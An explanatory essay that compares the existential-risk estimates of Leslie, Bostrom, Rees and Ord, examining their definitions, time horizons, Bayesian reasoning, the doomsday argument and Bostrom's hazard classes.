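# Personal estimates of existential risk, from John Leslie to Toby Ord

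## What a single-number estimate of existential risk says

An existential risk is a risk of an event that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, either by killing everyone or by leaving the survivors with no way back to a good future. Scholars have long studied particular dangers, such as nuclear war, asteroid impacts and engineered diseases, and a few have estimated the combined risk from all such dangers as a single number. Four of these personal estimates are the best known.

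The philosopher John Leslie published the earliest of the four estimates in his book *The End of the World*. Ronald Bracewell's review in Times Higher Education, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), quotes Leslie's chance that humanity avoids extinction for the next five centuries as "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". That leaves 30% for extinction. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it misguided to set the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote in *Our Final Century* that the odds are "no better than 50-50" that our present civilisation will survive to the end of the century. Tickell (2003) quoted that sentence in *A darker future for our pale blue dot* and doubted it. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, put the existential risk this century at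 around one in six.

| Author | Year | Figure | Event | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | 1996 | 30% | Human extinction | Five centuries |
| Bostrom | 2002 | Not below 25% | Existential catastrophe | None given |
| Rees | 2003 | 50% | Civilisational collapse | To the end of the 21st century |
| Ord | 2020 | One in six (about 17%) | Existential catastrophe | 100 years |

Only Ord's figure is a plain best guess. The other three are at the optimistic end of what each writer believed. Leslie put "as high as" before his chance of survival, Rees wrote "no better than", and Bostrom added that the best estimate may be considerably higher than 25%.

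### Which event

Readers of a single-number estimate of existential risk have to find out which event the author had in mind, because there is no convention for what the number refers to. When a weather forecaster says "30%", by contrast, everyone takes it to mean the chance of rain in their area tomorrow.

*Human extinction* is the death of every human being. It would be hard to cause because people live in almost every environment on Earth. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out in *Extinction of the human species* that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone and leave the survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

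*Civilisational collapse* is the loss of the present worldwide civilisation. Many people might survive it, and their descendants might rebuild. When the interviewer in Vision's *Our Fragile Future* called 50-50 odds of survival "rather horrendous", Rees replied that he meant the survival of civilisation and thought it unlikely that everyone would die.

*Existential catastrophe* is the term that needs most care. Bostrom called a risk existential if the bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord defines the catastrophe itself as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He sorts such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia.

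The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom's examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for ten years, though both would be horrible. A Reich that lasted forever would be different. Bostrom imagined a world government that uses advanced surveillance or mind control to protect itself against revolt, and so limits human development permanently. Nobody has to die early for this to happen, and the population might even grow. Ord describes a dystopia of this sort as a world in which civilisation is intact but has little or no value. Under both definitions, it is an existential catastrophe even without extinction or collapse.

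Extinction can also happen without an existential catastrophe. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, imagines humans evolving over millions of years into a wiser and more altruistic species. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct, but nothing would have gone wrong. In a darker case, digital minds descended from one religious extremist's brain destroy humanity and flourish across the cosmos. Taken literally, Bostrom's wording does not count this as a disaster, since intelligent life from Earth survives and thrives, though Torres notes that Bostrom does treat this kind of takeover as an existential risk. These cases are remote, and for the dangers that the four authors mostly worried about, it is safe to treat extinction as one kind of existential catastrophe.

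Torres's examples do show that "potential" involves a judgment about what is worth having. Bostrom counted it as an existential disaster if technology stalled for good and humanity never became "posthuman", his word for a society of beings with greatly enhanced minds, bodies and lifespans. Someone who does not share that hope could agree with all his forecasts and still reach a lower total by leaving that outcome out. The effect on Bostrom's own figure is probably small, because he thought such a permanent stall much less likely than sudden extinction. Philosophers have not settled on a definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the candidates and asks, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by a fall in the expected value of the future.

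If extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, nobody can consistently give existential catastrophe a lower probability than extinction over the same period. The probability given to collapse can be higher or lower than either. A person who expects survivors to rebuild can think collapse likely and existential catastrophe very unlikely, while a person who mainly fears a stable tyranny can think the reverse.

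### By when, and if people do what

An estimate that doesn't specify a time period is as hard to interpret as one that doesn't specify the event. A 25% chance of disaster by next Christmas calls for a very different reaction from a 25% chance over the next hundred thousand years. Over a long enough period, some sort of end is close to certain. Ord estimates that the Earth will remain habitable for roughly another billion years, and even a civilisation that spreads to the stars will eventually run out of usable resources.

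Bostrom's 25% is his estimate of the probability that humanity will fail, at any time, before it has realised a good part of its potential. The lack of a deadline does not make the figure trivial, because his definition of existential disaster excludes an end that comes on astronomical timescales, after humanity has realised that much of its potential.

The others do give a period, though not always a clear one. Ord writes of "this century" in his opening chapter, but his later table of estimates covers the next 100 years, as MichaelA notes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. This moves the end of the period from 2100 to 2120, a minor difference when the risk is one in six. The difference between one century and Leslie's five centuries is significant, and converting between them requires an assumption about how the risk changes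 over time.

An estimate also depends on what the person making it assumes people will do about the risk in the meantime. Suppose a doctor tells a smoker that the chance of a heart attack within ten years is 20% if the smoking continues. The smoker's insurer uses 15%, because some patients quit after such a warning. The doctor and the insurer need not disagree about anything. The doctor has assumed *business as usual*, meaning that efforts to reduce the risk stay at their present level, while the insurer has allowed for a response.

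Ord expected humanity to wake up to the danger and make substantial efforts against it, and his estimate of one in six takes those efforts into account. He said the figure would have been substantially higher under business as usual. Bostrom did not make his 25% conditional on either such efforts or business as usual. Rees came closer to stating a condition in the Vision interview, where he said his 50-50 odds showed that he was open-minded about whether things would improve over the next hundred years or end in some kind of catastrophe. That sounds like a forecast that includes the human response, but he did not say so explicitly.

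A business-as-usual estimate warns of the risk if people make no extra effort to reduce it, so it will be too high if they heed the warning. An estimate like Ord's already accounts for some of that effort, so lowering it because "surely we will do something about it" counts the same effort twice.

### Credences, frequencies and odds

All four numbers are *credences*, which are probabilities understood as a person's degree of belief. A *frequency* is a count of how often an event happens. Asteroid impacts have estimates of both kinds. Bostrom cites an estimated frequency of about one impact every half a million years for bodies a kilometre or more across, or about 1 in 5,000 per century. Astronomers have since worked out the paths of 95% of the asteroids of that size, and ÓhÉigeartaigh repeats Ord's estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the coming century. The estimate is lower because people know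 more about where large asteroids are, not because the asteroids have become rarer, and a credence ought to change as people learn more.

Bostrom's own example is the first atomic test, in 1945. Some people worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, so in one sense the chance was always zero. Bostrom still calls it an existential risk at the time, because given the knowledge then available there was some subjective probability of disaster, and decisions have to rest on subjective probabilities since nobody has anything better.

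People with different information can also hold different credences about the same event without anyone having miscounted. Shortly after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy told an adviser that the chance of its ending in nuclear war had been somewhere between one in three and even. Paul Nitze, who advised Kennedy's war council, put it at 10%. Neither of them knew that the Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons. Ord, who does know, says between 10 and 50%, and adds that he would have gone lower than they did on the information they had. The crisis happened once, so no tally of outcomes can show which of these figures was right. (None of them is an estimate of existential risk, either. To get one, Ord points out, it would be necessary to combine the chance of war with the chance that such a war ends humanity or its civilisation, which is far from certain.)

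Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much new evidence should change a credence, and it is simplest in terms of *odds*. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Rees's even odds are 1 to 1. Ord compares his "one in six" to Russian roulette, where one bullet and five empty chambers give odds of 1 to 5.

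Here is how the rule works. A drawer holds four twenty-sided dice and one four-sided die. Anna takes a die at random, keeps it hidden, rolls it and calls out "three". How likely is it that she has the four-sided die?

- Before the roll the answer was 1 in 5, or odds of 1 to 4. This is the *prior*.
- A four-sided die lands on three one time in four, and a twenty-sided die one time in twenty. A three is therefore five times as likely if Anna has the four-sided die. That ratio, 5, is the *Bayes factor*.
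- The rule is: posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor. Here the odds become 5 to 4, which is a probability of 5/9, or about 56%. This is the *posterior*.

If the drawer instead holds ninety-nine twenty-sided dice and one four-sided die, and Anna again calls out "three", the Bayes factor is still 5, but the prior odds are 1 to 99. The posterior odds are therefore 5 to 99, which makes the probability that the die is four-sided just under 5%. So two people can agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still reach very different probabilities, because they started with very different priors.

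Leslie's estimate is the oldest of the four. In *The end is nigh* (1996), he described starting from a low risk of extinction and raising it steeply because of the doomsday argument, which holds that our early place in human history would be surprising if humanity had a very long future.

### Why the authors relied on judgment

Some frequencies that look relevant to human extinction give far smaller numbers. Ord notes that mammal species typically last about a million years, which implies a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century if the risk is constant. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a calculation by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to put the risk from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 per year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century. Ord's one in six is more than a thousand times as high as either figure.

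Bostrom, Ord and Rees set aside figures based on humanity's survival so far because that record mostly predates the dangers that concern them. For almost all of that time nobody had nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from comet and asteroid impacts. Ord dates the change to the first atomic bomb, and expects most of the danger this century to come from technologies still in development, especially biotechnology and artificial intelligence. Rees also believes that twenty-first-century technology may threaten our civilisation. If they are right about where the danger lies, two hundred thousand years of survival are useful evidence about the risk from volcanoes but tell us very little about the risk from engineered viruses.

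For the new causes, there is almost nothing to count. Bostrom observes that smaller asteroid impacts help to quantify the risk of larger ones, but most of the serious existential risks have no precedent, not even a mild one. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that dangers may interact, which makes it hard to assign a probability even when each one alone is fairly well understood. He thinks it reasonable to regard Ord's figures as containing some guesswork.

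Ord thought it was better to give a number than to give none. He argues that a phrase such as "a grave risk of human extinction" could mean anything from 1% to 99%, so readers cannot usefully disagree with it. This is a fair argument for stating a credence, but it is not evidence that the credence is a good one. Ord himself said that his figures cannot be precise and are open to revision.

Bostrom wrote that even a probability of about 1% would justify very serious attention to existential risks, given how much is at stake. His case for studying them would therefore hold even if his 25% estimate were twenty-five times too high.

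## Leslie's 30% chance of extinction within five centuries

Leslie first surveyed the things that might kill everyone and estimated a chance of about 5% that humanity would die out within five centuries. He then raised that figure to 30% because of the doomsday argument. So five-sixths of his final estimate comes from an argument about probability, and few people who have considered that argument accept its conclusion.

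### The survey of dangers

In his article of February 1996, Leslie called the 5% a "guesstimate", though he said it wasn't arbitrary. Nuclear bombs remained after the Soviet Union collapsed, and even poor countries were acquiring them. Genetic engineers could design new diseases as weapons, and a country that used one might find that its own vaccine didn't work. Ozone loss could harm the plankton in the oceans. Warming might release methane from the land and the seabed, which would cause more warming and might start a runaway process. Leslie also wondered whether humans might soon face a natural disease like myxomatosis, which killed 99.8% of infected rabbits when it first reached Australia.

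Leslie also listed stranger dangers. A physics experiment might create a lump of quark matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself. Or it might push empty space into a lower-energy state, and the change would then spread at almost the speed of light. Self-copying nanomachines might overrun the planet, but probably not for two or three centuries. Computers worried him more in the near term, because they help to control nuclear weapons and because several people working on artificial intelligence had suggested that it might be good if computers replaced humans. Many philosophers hold that people who never come to exist have no right to be born, and Leslie thought this moral doctrine threatened our survival, provided that people listen to philosophers.

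The book has a longer list of threats, which Bracewell copied out in his review for Times Higher Education. It includes volcanoes, hostile extraterrestrials and an unwillingness to rear children. "Something-we-know-not-what" appears twice, once among the natural disasters and once among the man-made ones.

John Reilly, who reviewed the book in 1998 in *The Long View*, complained that Leslie piled up these scenarios without much attention to order or plausibility. He thought the danger from physics experiments was imaginary. That doesn't make the 5% too high, since a danger with a negligible probability adds almost nothing to the total. But Leslie assigned no probability to any single danger in his article, so a reader can't tell whether the 5% comes mostly from nuclear war or mostly from disease, or how far it should fall if one of them went away.

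Bracewell, an electrical engineer, objected that Leslie had discussed risk assessment at length and then merely told his readers what he felt inclined to say. Leslie's stated reason for not combining the separate risks was that the total "cannot possibly exceed 100 per cent", but that is only a problem if the risks are added. Suppose ten independent dangers each have a 20% chance of killing everyone. Adding them gives an impossible 200%. The right method is to multiply the chances of survival. Multiplying ten 0.8s together gives about 0.11, so the combined risk is about 89%. Actuaries routinely use this method, which can never give more than 100%.

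So Leslie's reason was a poor one. A better one would have been that actuaries have death records for every cause, while he had no such records for human extinction. His dangers also aren't independent. A nuclear war might well lead to the release of an engineered disease, for example, and he would have had to guess how much the war raised the chance of one. A proper calculation would have been useful for showing which guesses the 5% depended on, but it would not have improved those guesses or brought him anywhere near 30%.

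### The doomsday argument

The Cambridge cosmologist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument in the early 1980s and kept fairly quiet about it. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom credits Leslie with the first clear statement in print, in 1989. *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*, a short introduction by Bostrom, builds up to the argument from two simpler cases.

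In the simplest case, a hundred people each sit in a closed cubicle. Ninety of the cubicles are blue on the outside and ten are red. You are in one of them and know nothing else. It seems you should be 90% confident that yours is blue, and if everyone bets on blue, ninety people will win. Bostrom calls the principle behind this the *self-sampling assumption*, which says that you should reason about your own position as if you were drawn at random from among all observers.

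Now suppose the cubicles are numbered from 1 to 100, and a fair coin decides how many people there are. If it lands heads, every cubicle has one person in it, and if it lands tails, only cubicles 1 to 10 do. You open your door and see you are in number 7. The chance of that was one in ten if the coin landed tails and one in a hundred if heads. The Bayes factor in favour of tails is therefore 10, which turns the even odds into 10 to 1, so you should be about 91% confident that there are only ten people.

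The last step replaces cubicle numbers with *birth ranks*. Your birth rank is your position in the order of all human births, and for people alive today it is around 60 billion. Let N be the number of humans who will ever live. If you reason as a random sample from all of them, the probability that you have any particular rank is 1/N, as long as N is at least as large as the rank. (Otherwise it is zero.) Comparing a short future with a long one then gives:

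posterior odds of the short future = prior odds × (N in the long future ÷ N in the short future)

The birth rank itself has dropped out of the formula. It only has to be smaller than both totals.

Bostrom works through a case with 200 billion humans in the short future and 200 trillion in the long one, which gives a Bayes factor of 1,000. Someone who starts with a 5% credence in the short future has prior odds of 1 to 19. The posterior odds are then 1,000 to 19, so the credence rises to 98%.

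Leslie preferred analogies to formulas. In one, a lottery as Reilly retells it, you are 98% sure that an urn holds a thousand names and give 2% to its holding only ten. Your name then comes out in the first three draws. This is a hundred times more likely with ten names than with a thousand, so the 2% rises to 67%. In the 1996 article, Leslie applied the same reasoning to population. Because the population has grown so fast, roughly one in ten of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. If humanity ends soon, you and I will have lived at a fairly ordinary time. If it lasts for many more centuries or colonises the galaxy, perhaps only one human in 10,000 will have lived when we did, or fewer than one in ten million. Compared with one in ten, those proportions give Bayes factors of 1,000 and more than a million in favour of humanity ending soon.

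The astrophysicist Richard Gott independently published a version of the argument that doesn't use a survey of dangers. If we are at a random point in the sequence of all human births, there is a 95% chance that we are not in the first or last 2.5%. With 60 billion births so far, that means between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion are still to come. Bostrom objects that Gott ignores everything else we know. Someone who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight, for example, shouldn't use its age to predict how long it will last. Leslie's version includes such knowledge in the prior, which is why he needed the 5%.

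### From 5% to 40%, or to 30%

Leslie published two different figures within about a month. In the article, he said he had raised his estimate of the risk of extinction within five centuries from 5% to 40%, leaving a 60% chance of survival. In the book, published in March 1996, he put the chance of survival at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent".

The 30% in Leslie's book already takes the doomsday argument into account. Leslie told the philosopher Quentin Smith in a private communication that his estimate was 5% before he considered the argument and 30% afterwards (Smith 1998, *John Leslie, The End Of The World*). Applying the argument to the 30% therefore counts it twice.

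Leslie's article does not explain the remaining gap between 30% and 40%, which is not large for a judgment of this kind. (Spread evenly over five centuries, 30% is about 7% per century.) The weight he gave to the doomsday argument in each case is more informative. Odds of 1 to 19 must be multiplied by a Bayes factor of about 13 to reach 40% (odds of 2 to 3) and by about 8 to reach 30% (odds of 3 to 7), both far below 1,000.

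A smaller factor makes the survey of dangers matter much more:

| Prior | Posterior with a factor of 8 | Posterior with a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 91% |
| 5% | 30% | 98% |
| 10% | 47% | 99% |

At full strength, the doomsday argument nearly outweighs the evidence about bombs and diseases. In Leslie's diluted version, a reader who thinks the survey supports a 1% risk of extinction instead of 5% should end up at 7%, so it is still worth debating the risks of nuclear war and plague.

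The same arithmetic shows why Leslie didn't regard the argument as a reason for despair. If disarmament and better medicine cut the prior from 5% to 2.5%, multiplying the odds by 8 gives a risk of 17% instead of 30%. He hoped that people who accepted the argument would work harder to reduce the dangers.

### Why Leslie stopped short of 98%

He told Smith that he went no higher than 30% because the universe may well be indeterministic to a significant extent. A version of the cubicle story in which the coin toss comes last shows why this might matter. Ten people wake up in cubicles 1 to 10, and tomorrow someone will toss a fair coin to decide whether to create ninety more. You are in cubicle 7. The calculation still gives a factor of 10 and a 91% probability of tails. But the coin is fair and hasn't been tossed yet, so it would be very odd to be 91% sure how it will land.

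Humanity may be in a similar position. If future chance events will decide whether we survive, there is no fact yet about how many humans there will be, so our birth rank can't be evidence about it and the 5% should stand. If causes already at work have settled the outcome, the future is more like an urn already filled, and the full factor applies. Leslie thought the world was probably indeterministic but wasn't certain, which seems to be why he raised the 5% only to 30%.

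Bostrom does not accept that indeterminism would seriously weaken the argument, and the formula has no term for when the total becomes fixed. He has also studied some bizarre consequences of the self-sampling assumption, and his annotated bibliography, *Preprint archive*, mentions an apparent conflict with the principle that your credence in a chance event should match its known chance. The coin in the pocket is one such conflict. Leslie responded by exempting events that are still open. Someone else might take the odd result as a sign that the formula is also wrong about coins that have already landed.

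Even if Leslie was right about indeterminism, that doesn't imply a 30% risk in particular. Suppose the risk is 98% if the outcome is already settled and 5% if it is still open, and we average the two, weighted by how likely each case is. The average is 30% if there is a 27% chance that the outcome is settled, and 40% if there is a 38% chance. Someone who thinks the future is probably open could sensibly choose either of those chances, but could also choose 10% or 45%, which would have given Leslie 14% or 47%.

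The doomsday argument can also give 30% without any indeterminism. The factor of 1,000 comes from comparing early extinction with an enormous future, but humanity could survive the next five centuries without having one. Suppose the short future has 100 billion humans in total and the long one has 800 billion. The factor is then 8, which raises 5% to about 30%. With a steady population of 12 billion and lifespans of 80 years, Bostrom's illustrative figures, it would take about 5,000 years to reach 800 billion. So a person who thinks the future is completely fixed, but expects survivors to last for thousands of years rather than millions, can also get from 5% to Leslie's 30%. The doomsday argument is compatible with his estimate and with almost any other above 5%.

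### Whether anyone is a random sample

Philosophers who reviewed the book disagreed about the doomsday argument. Smith notes that Antony Flew thought it manifestly valid. Tännsjö (1997), in *Doom soon?*, sympathised with the main thrust of the book but found the argument unconvincing. Of the reviewers, Mark Greenberg attacked the argument in the most detail, describing it in the London Review of Books in 1999 as a case of "probabilistic illusion".

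Greenberg starts from an urn that holds either 10 or 100 numbered balls. You draw ball 3, which favours the ten-ball urn by a factor of 10. He points out that this inference needs two conditions. First, every ball in the urn must have had an equal chance of selection. If balls 11 to 100 are heavy and sink out of reach, drawing ball 3 is no evidence of whether they are there. Second, ball 3 must be certain to be in the urn even if there are only ten balls. If the ten could be any ten of the hundred numbers, the chance that ball 3 is in the urn and you draw it is 1/10 × 1/10, or 1/100, the same as for the full urn.

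He then argues that people can't meet both conditions at once. If you could have had any birth rank, including one in the trillions, you might never have existed if humanity ends soon, just as ball 3 might not have been in the urn. If instead you were bound to be among the first 100 billion people whatever happened later, your early birth isn't evidence for either future.

Leslie replied that the only relevant probability is that of finding yourself in the twentieth century, given that you were born human. When Greenberg pressed him in a public exchange, Leslie said that we need to consider only the actual course of history, in which you definitely exist, and that a vast future population would make you exceptionally early even if you could not have been born later. Greenberg answered that in that case "you are unlikely to be exceptionally early" just means that a large future population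 is unlikely, which is the point in dispute.

Greenberg seems to be right about this exchange. Leslie's talk of "ordinary" and "exceptional" positions is also a poor guide to his own argument. If an urn holds either 20 or 40 names, including yours, and yours is the twentieth drawn, that favours 20 names by a factor of 2, even though twentieth is in the middle of forty and last of twenty. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) contains the same diagnosis: the shift arises because a larger total spreads its probability over more possible ranks, whether or not the beginning, middle or end of history is special.

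A defender can keep the formula without appealing to typicality, but then needs another reason to believe that the probability of your birth rank is 1/N. In the cubicle story, the reason is that you don't know your number before you open the door, and 1/N describes your ignorance. But nobody has ever known all about nuclear weapons and pandemics while having no idea how many humans came before them. Bostrom tried to describe a situation like that by imagining that humans are one of a million similar intelligent species, so that you don't know your rank among all observers. This doesn't help, because you still know that you are about the 60 billionth human. He concluded that the problem was unresolved and that sceptics could continue to raise it.

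Leslie also defended his argument by imagining a bet. If all humans who ever live bet that they are not among the very earliest, nearly all of them will win. Greenberg replied that the proportion of winners in a population need not equal any individual's probability of winning. A higher share of Floridians than of Georgians could die each year even if every person would be safer in Florida, because a larger share of Floridians are old. The people alive when Leslie publishes a book are not a random draw from all of history, and we know something about where in history they are.

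This matters for the 5% as well. Leslie estimated the risk for a humanity that had already reached 1996, so the short and the long future both begin there. Anyone making such an estimate is certain to be alive at the starting point whichever future is the real one, so being alive then can't favour either. Andreas Mogensen similarly concludes in *Doomsday rings twice* that once you know you occupy a place and time that would have exactly one observer on either hypothesis, your birth rank adds no further evidence. Elliott Sober doubted the sampling assumption on different grounds. In *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument* (2003), he treats it as an empirical claim and finds that tests of its consequences go against it.

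### Who counts as human

To use the formula, you have to decide whom to count in N, including whether descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence belong. This is the *reference class* problem. Leslie devoted part of the book to it, and Bostrom quotes his replies and answers them.

Leslie first thought that perhaps not much depended on what counted as human, because the next few centuries would be heavily populated if there was no disaster, and he saw little chance in that time of machines that people would want to call human. Bostrom pointed out that many experts already disagreed in 2002, and expected machines with human-level thought by about 2050.

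Leslie also suggested that you can choose the class to suit your question. To count the red balls in an urn, you first decide which shades count as red. Similarly, someone interested only in the future of two-armed humans can count only those. But then it seems that you could count only people born when you were or later. You would be near the start of that group and would have to conclude that the end is close. Leslie's answer was to adjust the prior. The chance that humanity would end in the week of your birth was tiny to begin with, so he thought the conclusion gave no cause for alarm.

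Bostrom's counterexample uses two classes that end at the same moment. Suppose you are sure that people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will exist for exactly as long as humans do, and you think there is a 25% chance that both will be gone by 2100. The adjusted probability still depends on which class you count. With made-up numbers, say the short future adds 10 billion people and the long one adds a trillion, all of whom learn about Crick and Watson, and that a billion people know about them so far. If you count all humans, the totals are 70 billion and 1,060 billion, a ratio of about 15, which raises the 25% to 83%. If you count only those who know about Crick and Watson, the totals are 11 billion and 1,001 billion, a ratio of 91, which raises it to 97%. Adjusting the prior can't fix this, because both calculations start from the same prior.

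Mogensen doesn't think this defeats the argument, because all reasoning from frequencies requires a choice of reference class, and we don't give up on induction for that reason. This is a fair defence of the idea that birth rank might be evidence for a shorter future. It is less helpful to someone who wants a percentage, since the percentage changes with the reference class.

### The self-indication reply

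One objection accepts the whole calculation but adds a premise that cancels its effect. Kopf, Krtouš and Page worked out an early version in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994), though Bostrom thinks the physicist and philosopher Dennis Dieks had the idea first. The premise, now known as the *self-indication assumption*, is that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number.

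In the earlier example with 200 billion and 200 trillion humans, the prior odds of the short future are 1 to 19. The long future has a thousand times as many people, so your existence favours it by a factor of 1,000, and the odds drop to 1 to 19,000. Your birth rank then favours the short future by a factor of 1,000, which brings the odds back to 1 to 19. The two factors cancel exactly whatever the totals are, and whatever the reference class is, as long as you use the same one both times. If this reply is correct, Leslie should have stayed at 5%.

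His answer to Greenberg applies here too. He thought we should take it as given that we were born, and he found it counterintuitive that a person's chances of being born should go up with the number of humans. Many people share that intuition, and the self-indication assumption has a strange consequence of its own. Imagine two theories of the universe that fit all the evidence equally well, except that one implies a trillion times as many observers. A philosopher who accepts the assumption can announce that this theory is a trillion times likelier than its rival, and tell the physicists not to bother with the experiment that would decide between them. Bostrom calls this character the presumptuous philosopher. The physicist Ken Olum accepts the consequence, while Bostrom takes it as a reason to reject the assumption. (He believes that the doomsday argument fails too, but for other reasons.)

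### Leslie's later papers

Leslie kept defending the argument for years but became vaguer about what followed from it. In *Risking human extinction* (1999), he listed much the same threats and said that even a weakened form of the argument, which allows that the world is probably indeterministic, should make people more reluctant to believe in a long human future. He added that humans may well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries, which fits the book's 70% better than the article's 60%.

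He relied more heavily on indeterminism in *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (2008). He had defended the possibility of an infinitely long afterlife, but the reasoning that counts against our being very early humans also seems to count against our being at the very start of an endless existence. He offered two possible answers. Such arguments may be unable to support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in a non-deterministic world, and they may fail for infinite sequences.

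In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010), Leslie granted that how to apply Carter's principle was controversial. He thought it safe to conclude only that humanity's chances of colonising the galaxy "cannot be high", and that we should work to make them as high as possible. This differs from his 1996 claim. A small population that stayed on Earth could last for a very long time before enough people were born to make our own births look surprisingly early, so a person could agree with Leslie about the galaxy and still think extinction within five centuries is unlikely.

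## Bostrom's view that less than 25% would be misguided

Near the end of his 2002 paper, in a short passage on weighing the evidence, Bostrom gives his "subjective opinion" that setting the probability of an existential disaster lower than 25% "would be misguided". He doesn't state his own best estimate. The 25% figure comes with a much longer discussion of the dangers than Leslie's 30%, but with no arithmetic.

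The paraphrase "not less than 25%" slightly understates Bostrom's claim. Someone who says "I'd put it at 40%" is reporting a credence, whereas Bostrom is saying that people whose credence is 10% have made a mistake. To show that, he needs an argument that 10% is too low, not just reasons to worry. Later in the paper he allows that responsible thinkers could make "a fairly broad range" of estimates. This fits his earlier claim if the range starts at 25%, but he doesn't say that it does.

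Other paraphrases change the event. According to *the likelihood of extinction*, a page from Effective Altruism Concepts, Bostrom puts the odds of human extinction above 25% without giving a date. He indeed gave no date, but his figure also covers futures in which people survive, so his credence in extinction alone could be below 25%.

### The missing deadline

Bostrom restated the figure in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), with "no time limit" in brackets after it. The same passage discusses extinction within a hundred thousand years, a period he chose only for the sake of being specific, but he didn't apply it to the 25%.

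A 25% risk spread evenly over 100,000 years is about 1 in 3,500 per century. If it all falls within the next two centuries, it is about 13% in each.

Bostrom listed some reasons to expect the risk to come early. Superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human mind, might arrive within a few centuries, and a civilisation that survived its arrival could then use it for planning. Colonies around other stars would make it harder for one disaster to kill everyone. Most revolutionary inventions may exist within a few centuries, so if one is going to destroy us, it may well do so by then. He offered these as arguments that one might make, not as his own forecast. Reading the 25% as a figure for the next century or two therefore requires an assumption he did not state.

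### The list of hazards

Bostrom sorted the hazards into four classes. He took their names partly from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "Not with a bang but a whimper".

| Class | What happens | Hazards at the top of the list | Bostrom's remark on probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war | None for the class as a whole |
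| Crunches | Humans survive but never become posthuman | Exhausted resources, a world government that stops progress | Much less likely than a bang |
| Shrieks | A posthuman world arises but achieves very little of what is desirable | Takeover by one uploaded mind, flawed superintelligence | Substantial |
| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value | Evolution that erodes our values, hostile aliens | Significant for both of these |

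Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability. The deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first. He was thinking of bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves and could eat the biosphere. He thought they would be considerably easier to build than a defence against them, and that two rival powers racing to build them would each have a reason to strike first. Nuclear war came second, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down came third. Badly programmed superintelligence and engineered viruses followed, and natural disease, asteroids and runaway warming were at the bottom.

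Bostrom proposed estimating our chance of success by giving each hazard a probability, adding the probabilities, and subtracting the sum from one. Leslie's worry about sums above 100% doesn't arise if each number is the chance that a particular hazard is the one that ruins our future, since only one of them can be. Bostrom ranked the hazards but didn't assign them probabilities, and he meant even the ranking as a basis for discussion rather than a firm assertion.

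Bostrom ranks eleven bangs by probability, but his ranking is equally consistent with a combined probability of 22% or 1.1%. Nanotechnology, which he ranks first, must have at least one-eleventh of the total, which is at least 2% in the first case and at least 0.1% in the second.

Counting the entries doesn't help either, because Bostrom could easily have written a shorter list. The four lists have 23 entries between them, so an average of only 1.1% each would be enough for 25%. But he counted deliberate and accidental misuse of nanotechnology separately, and he put flawed superintelligence under both bangs and shrieks. Four of the 23 entries are "something unforeseen", which nobody can estimate by studying it.

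Bostrom later made some of the leading hazards sound less deadly. In *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (2006), an essay for the World Economic Forum's annual magazine, he wrote that existing nuclear stockpiles were probably too small to cause extinction even in an all-out war, though future arms races might change that. In 2009 he found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but could never rebuild from. He also noted that there was still no consensus on whether the nanotechnology he feared was feasible.

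He repeated the 25% in both essays without saying whether any of this affected it. Perhaps it shouldn't have, if he had become more worried about something else. But he never said how much of the 25% came from nuclear war or from nanotechnology, so a reader who has stopped worrying about one of them can't work out how much to lower the estimate.

### The indirect arguments

Bostrom also looked for general facts about the world that are relevant to our chances of survival, so that he would not have to rely entirely on guesses about future inventions.

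The Fermi paradox is that we see no sign of extraterrestrial life, although it might have started on a great many planets. Bostrom infers that at least one step between a bare planet and a civilisation visible across space must be extremely improbable. He calls this step the Great Filter, a term from the economist Robin Hanson. If it is still ahead of us, perhaps nearly every civilisation at about our level destroys itself.

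If there are a billion Earth-like planets within view and none has a visible civilisation, the chance of such a planet producing one is probably not much more than one in a billion. That chance is the product of the chances of many steps, and we can't tell from the empty sky which steps are hard. If life begins on one planet in a billion and the rest is easy, our prospects are excellent. If life and intelligence are common, almost every civilisation like ours must fail, or at least never spread in a way we could see.

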